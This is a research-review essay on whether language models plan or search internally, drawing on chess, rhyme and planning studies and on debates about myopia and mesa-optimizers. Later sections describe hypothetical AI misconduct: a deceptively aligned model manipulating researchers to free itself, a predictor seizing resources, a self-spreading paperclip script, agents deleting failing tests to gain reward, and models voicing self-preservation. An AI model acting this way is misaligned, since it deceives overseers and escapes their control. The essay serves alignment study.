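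Hudson's 2022 draft response was even more pessimistic. It compared three methods: generating random options and discarding the bad ones, improving a single option step by step, and repeatedly halving the space of options. Hudson found that a definition broad enough to cover all three was too broad to use. Hudson also argued that a network can only approximate an open-ended search with a series of heuristics, because a forward pass has a fixed number of steps. Selection and control would then both be arrangements of heuristics.

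Hudson suggested looking for components of search instead, such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options. A commenter proposed testing for this in chess networks by training probes to read possible continuations and checking whether bad ones are easier to find in earlier layers than in later ones. If so, that would suggest the network generates bad options and then eliminates them.

### Telling search from heuristics

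A test for internal search can be useful without a definition that covers every possible search. Under the 2019 definition, a network that searches must represent at least two options, score them by the same standard, and let the scores determine its output. Good answers alone don't show that a network does any of these things, and neither does a probe that finds one future move.

Suppose a chess network has two winning lines, one with a knight and one with a rook, and estimates its chance of winning at 0.9. If it compares the lines and takes the better one, preventing it from considering one line, whichever it is, should leave the estimate at 0.9, while preventing it from considering both might lower the estimate to 0.2. If the network only adds up promising features, its estimate might drop to 0.55 after losing either line and to 0.2 after losing both.

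Even the first pattern could come from heuristics if the network had learned to recognise both ways of winning. So the test also needs problems where recognition fails, such as the one where the shop runs out of 3s.

### Rhymes, story endings and "a" versus "an"

In 2020, outsiders could test GPT-3 only by prompting it. orthonormal took its failure to rhyme as a sign that it wasn't planning, since a poet who wants a rhyme has to steer the line towards one. Gwern replied that the tokens don't show how words sound. GPT-3 reads each token as a number, and the numbers for "gold" and "old" don't indicate that the words rhyme. The network could learn that only from how people use them. So a missed rhyme might mean that GPT-3 didn't plan, or that it didn't know which words rhyme.

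Successful rhymes would also have been ambiguous, because a model might choose "old" at the start of a line and write towards it, or might reach the last word and choose whatever rhyme fit.

The forecasts about GPT-4 had the same problem. orthonormal expected it to be able to plan a satisfying ending to a story, while Maxwell expected either another failure or some general internal lookahead. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues described in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* how they had tested an early version by asking for a short poem whose last sentence repeated the words of the first in reverse order. GPT-4 began with an ordinary sentence about hearing a voice across a crowd that made no sense when its words were reversed.

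This is decent evidence that the model hadn't prepared the last line when it wrote the first. But the test doesn't settle orthonormal's forecast, because a reversible sentence is a much stranger requirement than a good ending. A well-plotted story wouldn't have confirmed Maxwell's lookahead, since a model can learn how stories usually end.

Another test used the choice between "a" and "an". In late 2020, a commenter on Maxwell's post tried it on GPT-3 and concluded that the model probably looked ahead, then published a revised version to improve the logic. In a later thread, someone reported that the pretrained GPT-3 tended to choose the right article before words like "tiger" and "orangutan".

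These results are good evidence that the model's predictions take later words into account, but they don't show how. After a description of a large striped cat, a network that first predicts "tiger" and uses that to select "a" would give the same output as one that has only learned which article usually follows such descriptions.

Another proposal was to insert long runs of a meaningless word at random places in the training text. If the runs were rare, an accurate model would give the word only a tiny probability outside them. A model that traded accuracy now for easier predictions later might predict the word too often. The proposer doubted that GPT-3 would do so, because its training does not reward this trade. The test would be a reasonable way to detect the trade, but a network could pass or fail it without comparing continuations.

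### Puzzles where the first step is the hard one

Maxwell proposed a travelling salesman test that would have checked for search more directly, but nobody in the thread ran it. Maxwell suspected that GPT would tend to use heuristics rather than search, so suggested problems with little structure for heuristics to exploit, starting with easy ones and gradually making them harder.

One difficulty with the idea is that a network that predicts a salesman's best route town by town can get most of its predictions right by always choosing the nearest unvisited town. For example, if the salesman starts at kilometre 0 on a straight road and has to visit towns at −2, 1 and 5, this rule gives the order 1, −2, 5, a trip of 11 kilometres. The best order is −2, 1, 5, which takes 9. But once the salesman has gone to −2, the rule gets the rest of the route right, so only the first step requires looking ahead.

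Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) studied a puzzle with the same property in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. In one version, five corridors lead out from one room, and the network reads a scrambled list of which rooms connect. It then has to name, in order, the rooms on the way to the end of a particular corridor. Choosing the first room requires tracing the corridor back from its end. But each later room follows from the one before, and training always shows the network the correct earlier rooms.

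The networks learned the easy steps and guessed the first one. With five corridors, they got the first room right 20 per cent of the time, for a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, on that room. A full solution would lower the loss, but it takes several lookups in a row, and a partly built chain gives little or no benefit. Predicting the later rooms might have taught the networks parts of the chain, but they could already predict those rooms using the easy steps. The networks did learn the task when the researchers had them write the route backwards, which made each step easy.

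This is some of the best evidence against inferring, as Maxwell did, that training will produce lookahead just because lookahead would improve predictions. But the puzzle is artificial, and ordinary text may offer many easier steps towards learning to look ahead.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They trained small transformers to find the next step on a path through a network of connected points. With the right mix of training problems, the transformers learned the task, and the researchers then extracted the method. The transformer works out which points can be reached from each point, for all points in parallel, and each layer extends the range by combining the previous layer's results. If A leads to B in four steps and B leads to C in four, the next layer can record that A leads to C. In principle the range can double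 with each layer, so six layers could cover 64 steps.

The title refers to the results on larger graphs, which were harder for the transformers to learn. Neither adding parameters nor training them to write out their steps fixed the problem. The experiments used small networks trained only on graphs, so they are weak evidence about what large models can do when they reason at length. They do show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can search fairly deeply, which weakens Millidge's architectural argument. They also show that training doesn't reliably find a search even when the network has room for one.

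Whether the method counts as search again depends on the definition. It explores many paths and tracks which points are reachable, but it doesn't score the paths against each other.

### A chess network that represents its later moves

In 2022, Vendrov and a commenter disagreed about whether AlphaZero's network searches when it plays without its tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. It belongs to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and they studied it without the tree search, so that it picked each move in one forward pass.

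The network is a transformer with the squares of the board in place of tokens. The researchers started with puzzles for human players and kept those where the opponent had one clear reply, so that they had only one correct follow-up move to look for. Jenner explained the details to Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*.

A probe could identify that follow-up move from the network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy. The researchers trained the same probe on a network with random weights, to check that the accuracy didn't come entirely from the probe itself. On the trained network, the probe's accuracy rose in later layers. Jenner said he wouldn't have trusted any claim about the network's method based on the probe alone.

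The interventions are more convincing. In one, the researchers ran the network on an altered position, then copied the activations for a single square into its run on the original position. Some squares are bound to matter because of how the network represents moves. Among the rest, the square where the follow-up move would land had the largest effect on average, even when compared with whichever other square mattered most in each position.

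They also found an attention head that seems to carry information from that square back to the square where the immediate move lands. Zeroing the one number in the head that governs this flow of information did more damage than zeroing all its other numbers. Small changes like this often reduced the probability of the best move from 50 or 60 per cent to about 10 per cent, while changes of the same size elsewhere had almost no effect.

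In some puzzles there was no effect, even after the filtering. Jenner thought many of these cases had reasonable explanations but might still give readers reason to be sceptical. The researchers also could not use the probe to make the network choose a different sensible move.

The experiments show that the network uses information about a future move to choose its present one, but not how. It might compare its possible moves by computing what follows each, or it might work backward from a checkmate, which may not involve comparing moves.

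Jenner's group briefly tried a test much like the one with the knight and the rook. In positions with two ways to start a checkmate, the network's evaluation stayed high when they interfered with one, but it no longer evaluated the position as winning when they interfered with both. Jenner told Filan that the result looked like a logical "or" or a maximum. This is the closest any of these chess experiments came to showing a comparison, but it covered only a few puzzles set up by hand, and the group didn't publish it because they had no easy way to find many more. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the same network considers several lines of play and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

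A network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, is a clearer case. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung, Krueger and colleagues found that the network forms plans for where to push the boxes. Changing the plans changed what it did, and giving it extra time to compute improved its play. Its method looked like a search running forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares at the same time. The network learned from rewards and was recurrent, a design that Vendrov and Maxwell both thought more favourable to search.

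Neither network predicts human text. Jenner suspected that planning in a language model might look quite different and thought it would be much harder to find.

### Preparing for later tokens

Training on existing text doesn't reward a prediction for making later predictions easier, but it can reward the computation behind it for that. For example, a transformer can reuse its activations from the fifth token of a text when it processes the ninth. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights partly according to how those activations contributed to the error in the ninth prediction.

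In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine distinguished two reasons those activations might be useful later. One is pre-caching, in which a network does extra work at the fifth token that doesn't help predict the sixth, to have the result ready for later. The other is the breadcrumbs hypothesis, in which the features that best predict the sixth token happen to help with the ninth as well.

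To separate the two, they trained some transformers with a modified gradient descent in which the loss at each position did not affect the computation at earlier positions. This training did not reward preparing anything for later positions. If ordinary transformers rely heavily on such preparation, they should predict much better than the ones trained this way.

There was clear evidence of preparation on an artificial task designed to reward it. On ordinary text, the difference was small for a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, which fits the breadcrumbs hypothesis better. The difference grew with model size across a family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

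So even when training can reward preparation, smaller language models seem to do little of it. We also can't tell from this result whether the preparation in larger models involves planning. A network that kept a running total in case it was useful for a later sentence would be pre-caching without comparing options. A network could also look ahead without pre-caching, if considering later words helped it predict the next one, as when choosing between "a" and "an".

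### Planned rhymes

In 2025 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the question of rhyme with much better tools. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company had released in 2024, completes a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

The researchers expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. To check, they built a substitute for parts of the network. The substitute's components, called features, each correspond roughly to a recognisable idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

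They then changed those features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they also inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", although this didn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, inserting a new target word produced a line ending in it about 70 per cent of the time.

This is strong evidence that the model picks a target word in advance and writes towards it. It also at least partly supports Gwern's side of the 2020 dispute, because it shows that planning and knowledge of sounds are separate. Researchers can now look for a plan directly instead of inferring from a bad rhyme that there was none. It doesn't show that GPT-3 planned its rhymes, since GPT-3 was a different model and much worse at rhyming.

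Picking the rhyme first is the shortcut that Maxwell's cheese poem would have allowed. It is less clear whether the model compares candidate words. "Rabbit" fits both the sound of "grab it" and the subject of carrots, so a network could arrive at it by association, with each clue strengthening the words it suggests. That is very close to the parallel weighing that Byrnes described. A search would also involve a step such as estimating how good a line ending in "rabbit" or "habit" could be, and picking the word that allows the better line. One test would be to forbid a word that the line needs to reach "rabbit" and see whether the model switches to "habit" before it starts writing.

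The researchers reported that the tracing method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute network doesn't reproduce everything the original does. Also, Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further after learning to predict text, so the couplet alone can't show whether it learned to plan from predicting text.

### Larger models and earlier stages of training

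Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) studied this last question in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, using Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model available in a pretrained version and a version trained further to follow instructions. They counted the model as planning only if it represented a later token in advance and that representation influenced the tokens leading up to it.

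Gemma improvised on the couplet about the carrot. On short programming tasks it planned only some of the time, and this could change from one token to the next. The further training refined the pretrained model's existing planning. This is the most direct evidence here that next-word prediction alone can teach a model to aim for a later token, although it comes from one small model and simple tasks.

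In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used a similar definition of planning, in which a representation of a later word has to cause that word and also shape the text before it. On simple tasks, this kind of planning increased with model size.

One task was the choice between "a" and "an". In the models that planned, features for a word like "accountant" became active before the article and caused the model to write "an". Prompts used in 2020 couldn't provide this evidence. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters succeeded less often but already had parts of the mechanism.

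On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. All of them were much smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, but size is only a rough guide to ability because a recent small model may have trained on far more text than GPT-3 did. The trend agrees with the growth in pre-caching that Wu, Morris and Levine found.

In all three studies of planned words, researchers tested whether a model has a target word and whether that target affects the words before it. A model could pass both tests by association alone. None of the researchers tested whether the model scores one target against another, as Jenner's group tried to do with two routes to checkmate.

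## Whether an internal search would have goals of its own

A model that compared "rabbit" and "habit" as endings for the second line of a couplet before writing it would be searching, but its objective might last only until the poem was finished. The more alarming possibility was a search that kept the same objective from one text to the next.

Many different objectives would fit a text predictor's training record. One network might aim only to get the present token right. Another might aim to get as many tokens right as possible over its whole existence, so easier texts and more computing power would help it. A third might aim to make paperclips, and predict well only because it has realised that gradient descent alters networks that predict badly. All three could give the same probabilities on the training text and so have the same loss.

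### An inner agent that understands its situation

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later became known for forecasts of AI progress, expected GPT-N to be misaligned because of mesa-optimizers. GPT-N was the name for an imagined successor to GPT-3. Krueger thought this misalignment less likely, but his answer to Barnett's question describes how such a model might go wrong.

In Krueger's scenario, researchers ask GPT-N for posts on AI alignment, and an agent inside the network knows that they will read and act on what it writes. To avoid being noticed, it has to stay within what Krueger called a "plausibility space" of acceptable arguments. But for many claims it could make a compelling case either way, and it would choose the side that served its goals. With bad luck, it would convince enough people that some step was safe when that step effectively set it free. Krueger thought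 that safety via debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, would leave it much less room to mislead people if the method worked.

He also described a risk that involves no inner agent. Text that is likely to come next may differ slightly from text that argues well, and researchers who relied on the model's text could drift towards false beliefs. Krueger thought the field was probably good enough at tracking the truth to avoid this, though less so if GPT-N made one plausible approach advance much faster than the others. So even consequential bad advice from a model wouldn't show that the model had a goal.

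Another commenter suggested that the inner goal could be prediction itself. A superintelligent GPT-N that wanted only to predict the next token might still try to break out and seize resources to predict it better. The commenter noted that it would have to do all this within a single inference step. This is a serious problem for the scenario, because any new computers would arrive long after the network had made its prediction, and only a network that also cared about later predictions would have a reason to want them.

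Maxwell feared that a planning ability would spread from chess problems to other uses, and this could be dangerous even without a bad goal at the start. A network with general lookahead might search for the idea that scored highest on some attribute that happened to correlate with harm. An agent that arose inside the network might look for side-channel attacks (ways to influence the software that generates its text or the system around it), especially if the training data described such attacks. Byrnes didn't expect this of GPT-3 because he thought it couldn't make the series of new insights it would need to understand itself and its situation.

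Maxwell also argued that competence is harder to reach than any particular aim. Turning one competent optimizer into another with a different aim probably takes a smaller change to the weights than turning an incompetent optimizer into a competent one. Training meant to produce a competent optimizer with human values could therefore first produce one with not-quite-human values, and running that one even briefly might be dangerous.

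This worry is reasonable for systems that people train to have values. It is weaker for text predictors, because it assumes that a competent optimizer will develop. And if aims are easy to change, gradient descent can also easily correct them, provided that a wrong aim makes the predictions worse.

### What training on fixed text rewards

In self-supervised training, such as next-token prediction, the right answers come from the data itself. Krueger thought this kind of training was safer than the alternatives available at the time, and he saw mesa-optimization as the main remaining danger.

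A network's predictions can't change the text during training, and distorting them to try to influence it raises the loss. In the letter about the leaking kettle, the right probability for "refund" was 0.57. If the network assigns 0.57, its average loss on whether the word is "refund" is about 0.68 nats. If it assigns 0.9 instead, because it would somehow benefit if readers expected refunds, its average loss rises to about 1.05 nats and the author's next word stays the same. Gradient descent will then push the probability back down. By contrast, a game-playing agent can raise its reward by taking an action that gains control of something useful.

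But the penalty applies only to text that occurs in training. Ofer, another commenter in Barnett's thread, imagined a GPT-N that had learned the distribution of human writing almost perfectly, except for text that began like a prompt from people trying to automate AI safety research. Some of the continuations it predicted for those prompts were manipulative and led researchers who read them to launch a dangerous AI. Training would not correct this error if the training text contained no such prompts.

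Training does leave a gap, because no training set covers everything. Ofer's account of what would happen in that gap is much more speculative. The network would have come to model agents elsewhere that want to take over the resources of careless civilisations, and those agents would deliberately shape the network's predictions there. Without an explanation of that kind, an uncorrected error is far more likely to be nonsense than skilled manipulation.

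Krueger didn't think fixed data solved the problem permanently. He told Maxwell that managing a system's incentives would probably work up to about a million times human intelligence, but not forever. He wasn't concerned about internal lookahead until it began to include things outside the intended software, such as the hardware, people or the physical world. Maxwell asked whether there was an easy way to detect when that had happened. Krueger's approach would instead remove the incentive to seek control, without restricting the lookahead. But he also worried that an AI with a good model of the world is more likely to infer that it should control the world as well as predict it. That could happen even in a network that had never been rewarded for control.

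### Why myopic training need not give a myopic model

A myopic system optimizes only its current prediction. Next-token training is myopic because it scores each prediction only on the token that follows. This doesn't guarantee that the trained network is myopic, because gradient descent selects for good predictions, and a network can make them in pursuit of a long-term goal.

Hubinger and colleagues had described the extreme case in 2019. They called it deceptive alignment, in which a network pursues the training objective as a means to some other end. They gave three conditions for it. The network's own objective has to extend past the next update to its weights, the network has to understand that training is selecting it for something, and it has to expect the threat of modification to pass.

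A large language model could meet the second condition, knowing that it is being trained, because its training data covers machine learning. The third, expecting training to end, is a fair guess for any model in training. The first, having an objective that lasts beyond the current text, is harder to meet, because predicting the next word of a recipe doesn't require an objective that lasts beyond the recipe. A network with such an objective would also have to use some of its capacity to decide to predict well, as Christiano had pointed out about small circuits. This makes deceptive alignment less likely, but the extra capacity needed could be small, and the loss doesn't otherwise distinguish the deceptive network from an honest one.

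Hubinger's 2020 proposal "AI safety via market making" distinguished two degrees of myopia. A per-step myopic system optimizes only for its current output. A per-episode myopic system may plan within one game or conversation but doesn't optimize for the next. Either would rule out deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned system behaves well in one episode for the sake of a later one. Hubinger thought per-step myopia would be considerably easier to check, because an inspector would only have to find out whether the system optimizes over several steps at all, rather than where that optimization stops.

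The check is hard to apply to a language model, where a step is one token. A model that picks "rabbit" at the line break is reasoning over several steps, though perhaps only to get the next word right. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), janus defined cognitive myopia as not considering the future at all, and argued that pretraining doesn't produce it, because looking ahead can improve the present prediction. A cognitively myopic system would probably also be much less capable. One commenter elsewhere proposed separating myopic perception from myopic action. On this account, GPT models may look ahead but use what they see only to predict the present token, and this myopia in action is what matters for safety.

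janus also wrote that a model will implicitly give up some accuracy on the next token for accuracy further on. Suppose a network has room for one more feature at the fifth token of a text. One candidate would lower the loss on the sixth token by 0.03 nats. Another would lower the loss on the ninth and tenth by 0.02 nats each. Training adds up the losses, so it favours the second, and the sixth prediction is worse than it could have been.

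Krueger asked whether this would happen even in a network with infinite capacity. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory, replied that he didn't think janus was claiming that. A network with room for both features wouldn't have to give up either one. Gradient descent makes the trade because space is limited, and the network doesn't need to have a goal of getting the ninth token right.

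The shortness of a forward pass does not by itself rule out long-term goals. *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, by habryka and dxu, compares a forward pass with the brain, which also does limited computation in any short period and yet pursues goals for years. However, a brain carries its state from one moment to the next, whereas a language model brings only its weights to a new text, so a lasting goal would have to take effect afresh each time. This is possible, but it is what training on fixed text gives the least reason to expect.

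### The dispute over whether GPT was myopic to begin with

These distinctions mattered more once companies trained their models further on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2023 a LessWrong commenter argued that pretrained GPT models were myopic by default and would have been nearly ideal for automating alignment research, as long as no second optimizer arose inside them. The commenter complained that OpenAI had removed this myopia by using RLHF and so made deceptive alignment possible.

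A researcher who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI disagreed, and thought GPT was no more or less myopic, in the relevant sense, than models trained with RLHF. Someone else asked why a pretrained model should count as myopic at all, when it is trained to imitate text by people who think ahead. A model could plausibly become far-sighted by learning to imitate such text. This is the imitation argument again, and it has the same weakness, since the foresight may belong only to the characters.

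In a related exchange, one side argued that because RLHF scores the whole answer, training pushes the model to choose each token for its effect on the rest. On this view, a superintelligent model at the lowest possible loss would work out which sequence of tokens was best at hacking its readers' brains and produce it one token at a time. A pure predictor would have no such incentive, and at its lowest loss it wouldn't use much more optimization power than the people who wrote the text it predicts.

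The reply was that this difference in myopia doesn't matter for deceptive alignment. The problem arises when a model cares about what happens after the episode, and neither kind of training rewards that. A model that optimized only within a single episode would be fine.

Both sides have a point because they are talking about different dangers. RLHF rewards manipulating the rater within a single answer, and pretraining doesn't. The two differ much less when it comes to goals that extend beyond the episode. RLHF could have destroyed a protection against deceptive alignment only if pretraining had provided one, and pretraining's only protection was that it didn't reward long-term goals.

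The researcher who had worked on RLHF thought it was a completely open empirical question how likely deceptive alignment would be if developers took simple countermeasures. The existing arguments made deceptive alignment plausible but couldn't justify a probability of 90 per cent rather than 50. They seem weaker for a model trained only on text, because its training doesn't even reward planning over a whole answer.

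### A harmless predictor and a shell script

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) accepts nearly all of the reassuring case, then tells a story in which it doesn't make the system safe. The system is a very capable GPT with no wants or memory. One forward pass is equivalent to perhaps ten seconds of coherent human thought. It doesn't know the date or which computer it is running on. Its developers have tuned it to answer questions, so it isn't purely a pretrained model, but they kept most of its weights fixed.

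The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that does the following:

1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks a fresh copy of the model to write code that carries the idea out.
3. It runs that code.

The model needs no hidden motive to write the program. It only has to recognise that language models can turn ideas into code and that a helpful assistant would know this. In the main version of the story, the user reads the program, sees that it could send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders, and doesn't run it.

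Veedrac then asks what would happen if the user did. The program might crash, or it might order too many paperclips. Or one copy of the model might notice that the copies are poorly coordinated and suggest a fix, such as telling later copies how much time is left. Another copy then makes the fix by rewriting the program that called it. The new version can improve itself, and programs spread across the user's machines. Eventually one branch starts keeping its results in a database, pulls ahead of the others and shuts them down. All the development has taken place in the programs around the model, which is no smarter than before.

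This story does not need to contain a mesa-optimizer by the 2019 definition. The aim persists because the program starts every request with the same sentence about getting the most paperclips. Veedrac concludes that the danger lies in optimization itself, and that agents are only the most accessible tool for it. This is a serious objection to the view that a model is safe once it has no goals of its own.

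The runaway ending is less convincing than the script. If each request yields five ideas, the number of programs keeps growing only when, on average, more than one of the five leads to working code that queries the model for more ideas. An idea like ordering from a shop doesn't lead to such code. Veedrac answers that only one branch has to survive, but that branch must still keep producing others.

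The ending in which the user declines to run the code also shows an important difference between a predictor and an agent with goals. Veedrac acknowledges that an intelligent agent that wanted the program to run would have made it hard to refuse, and the predictor in the story did not try to. Krueger's inner agent would have chosen its words to get past the reader. Users of a model without goals therefore keep a safeguard, the ability to refuse, that a scheming model would try to remove.

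### Systems that people train to act

In December 2021 orthonormal reassessed the worry behind "Developmental Stages of GPTs" and concluded that developers would build goal-directed systems before inner optimizers came to matter. A later commenter took a similar view, writing that base models aren't agents at all, myopic or otherwise, and that the risk comes from using reinforcement learning to turn them into agents.

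The first half of orthonormal's forecast has come true. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, without having to wait for a search to appear by accident inside a text predictor. Running such an agent resembles running Veedrac's script, since a program executes what the model writes and feeds back the results.

When one of these agents misbehaves, the cause may be reinforcement learning, which the pretrained model never had, rather than a mesa-optimizer of the kind discussed in 2020. Suppose a coding agent is rewarded whenever all the tests pass. Fixing the bug works 30 per cent of the time, and deleting the failing test works 95 per cent of the time. A pretrained model might give deletion a probability of 2 per cent, if that is how often programmers do it in similar text. Reinforcement learning will raise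 that probability, because deletion is rewarded more often. An agent's deletion of tests is therefore evidence about its rewards, but reveals very little about any goals it had before reinforcement learning.

A fair comparison would run the pretrained model in the same program, with the same tools, and count how often it deletes tests. If it does so about as often as people do, prediction explains the behaviour. Without such a comparison, it is easy to blame the wrong stage of training. For example, critics of RLHF cited a post by janus on "mode collapse", in which a model's answers lose their variety. One commenter pointed out that the model in the post, text-davinci-002, had never been through RLHF. OpenAI had trained it further on good examples written by people.

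Some troubling behaviour appears in models that have only been pretrained. In 2022 Anthropic researchers found that models trained with RLHF produced text expressing a desire for self-preservation, and that sufficiently large pretrained models did much the same. This suggests that RLHF is not the only cause. But it is weak evidence that the network has a goal, because a model that predicts text by people and about fictional robots should produce characters who don't want to die. Several commenters on the results preferred this explanation, and thought that larger models portray such characters more realistically.

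If a network had an aim of its own, that aim should affect its predictions whichever character it was simulating. Researchers could have a pretrained model continue the speeches of a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, or of people for and against shutting down an AI system, and compare its probabilities with what such people write. If the errors favoured the same outcome on both sides, the characters' aims couldn't explain them. A bias in the training text might explain them, so the researchers would have to rule that out. A deceptively aligned network would still pass, because it would predict accurately wherever it detected a test.
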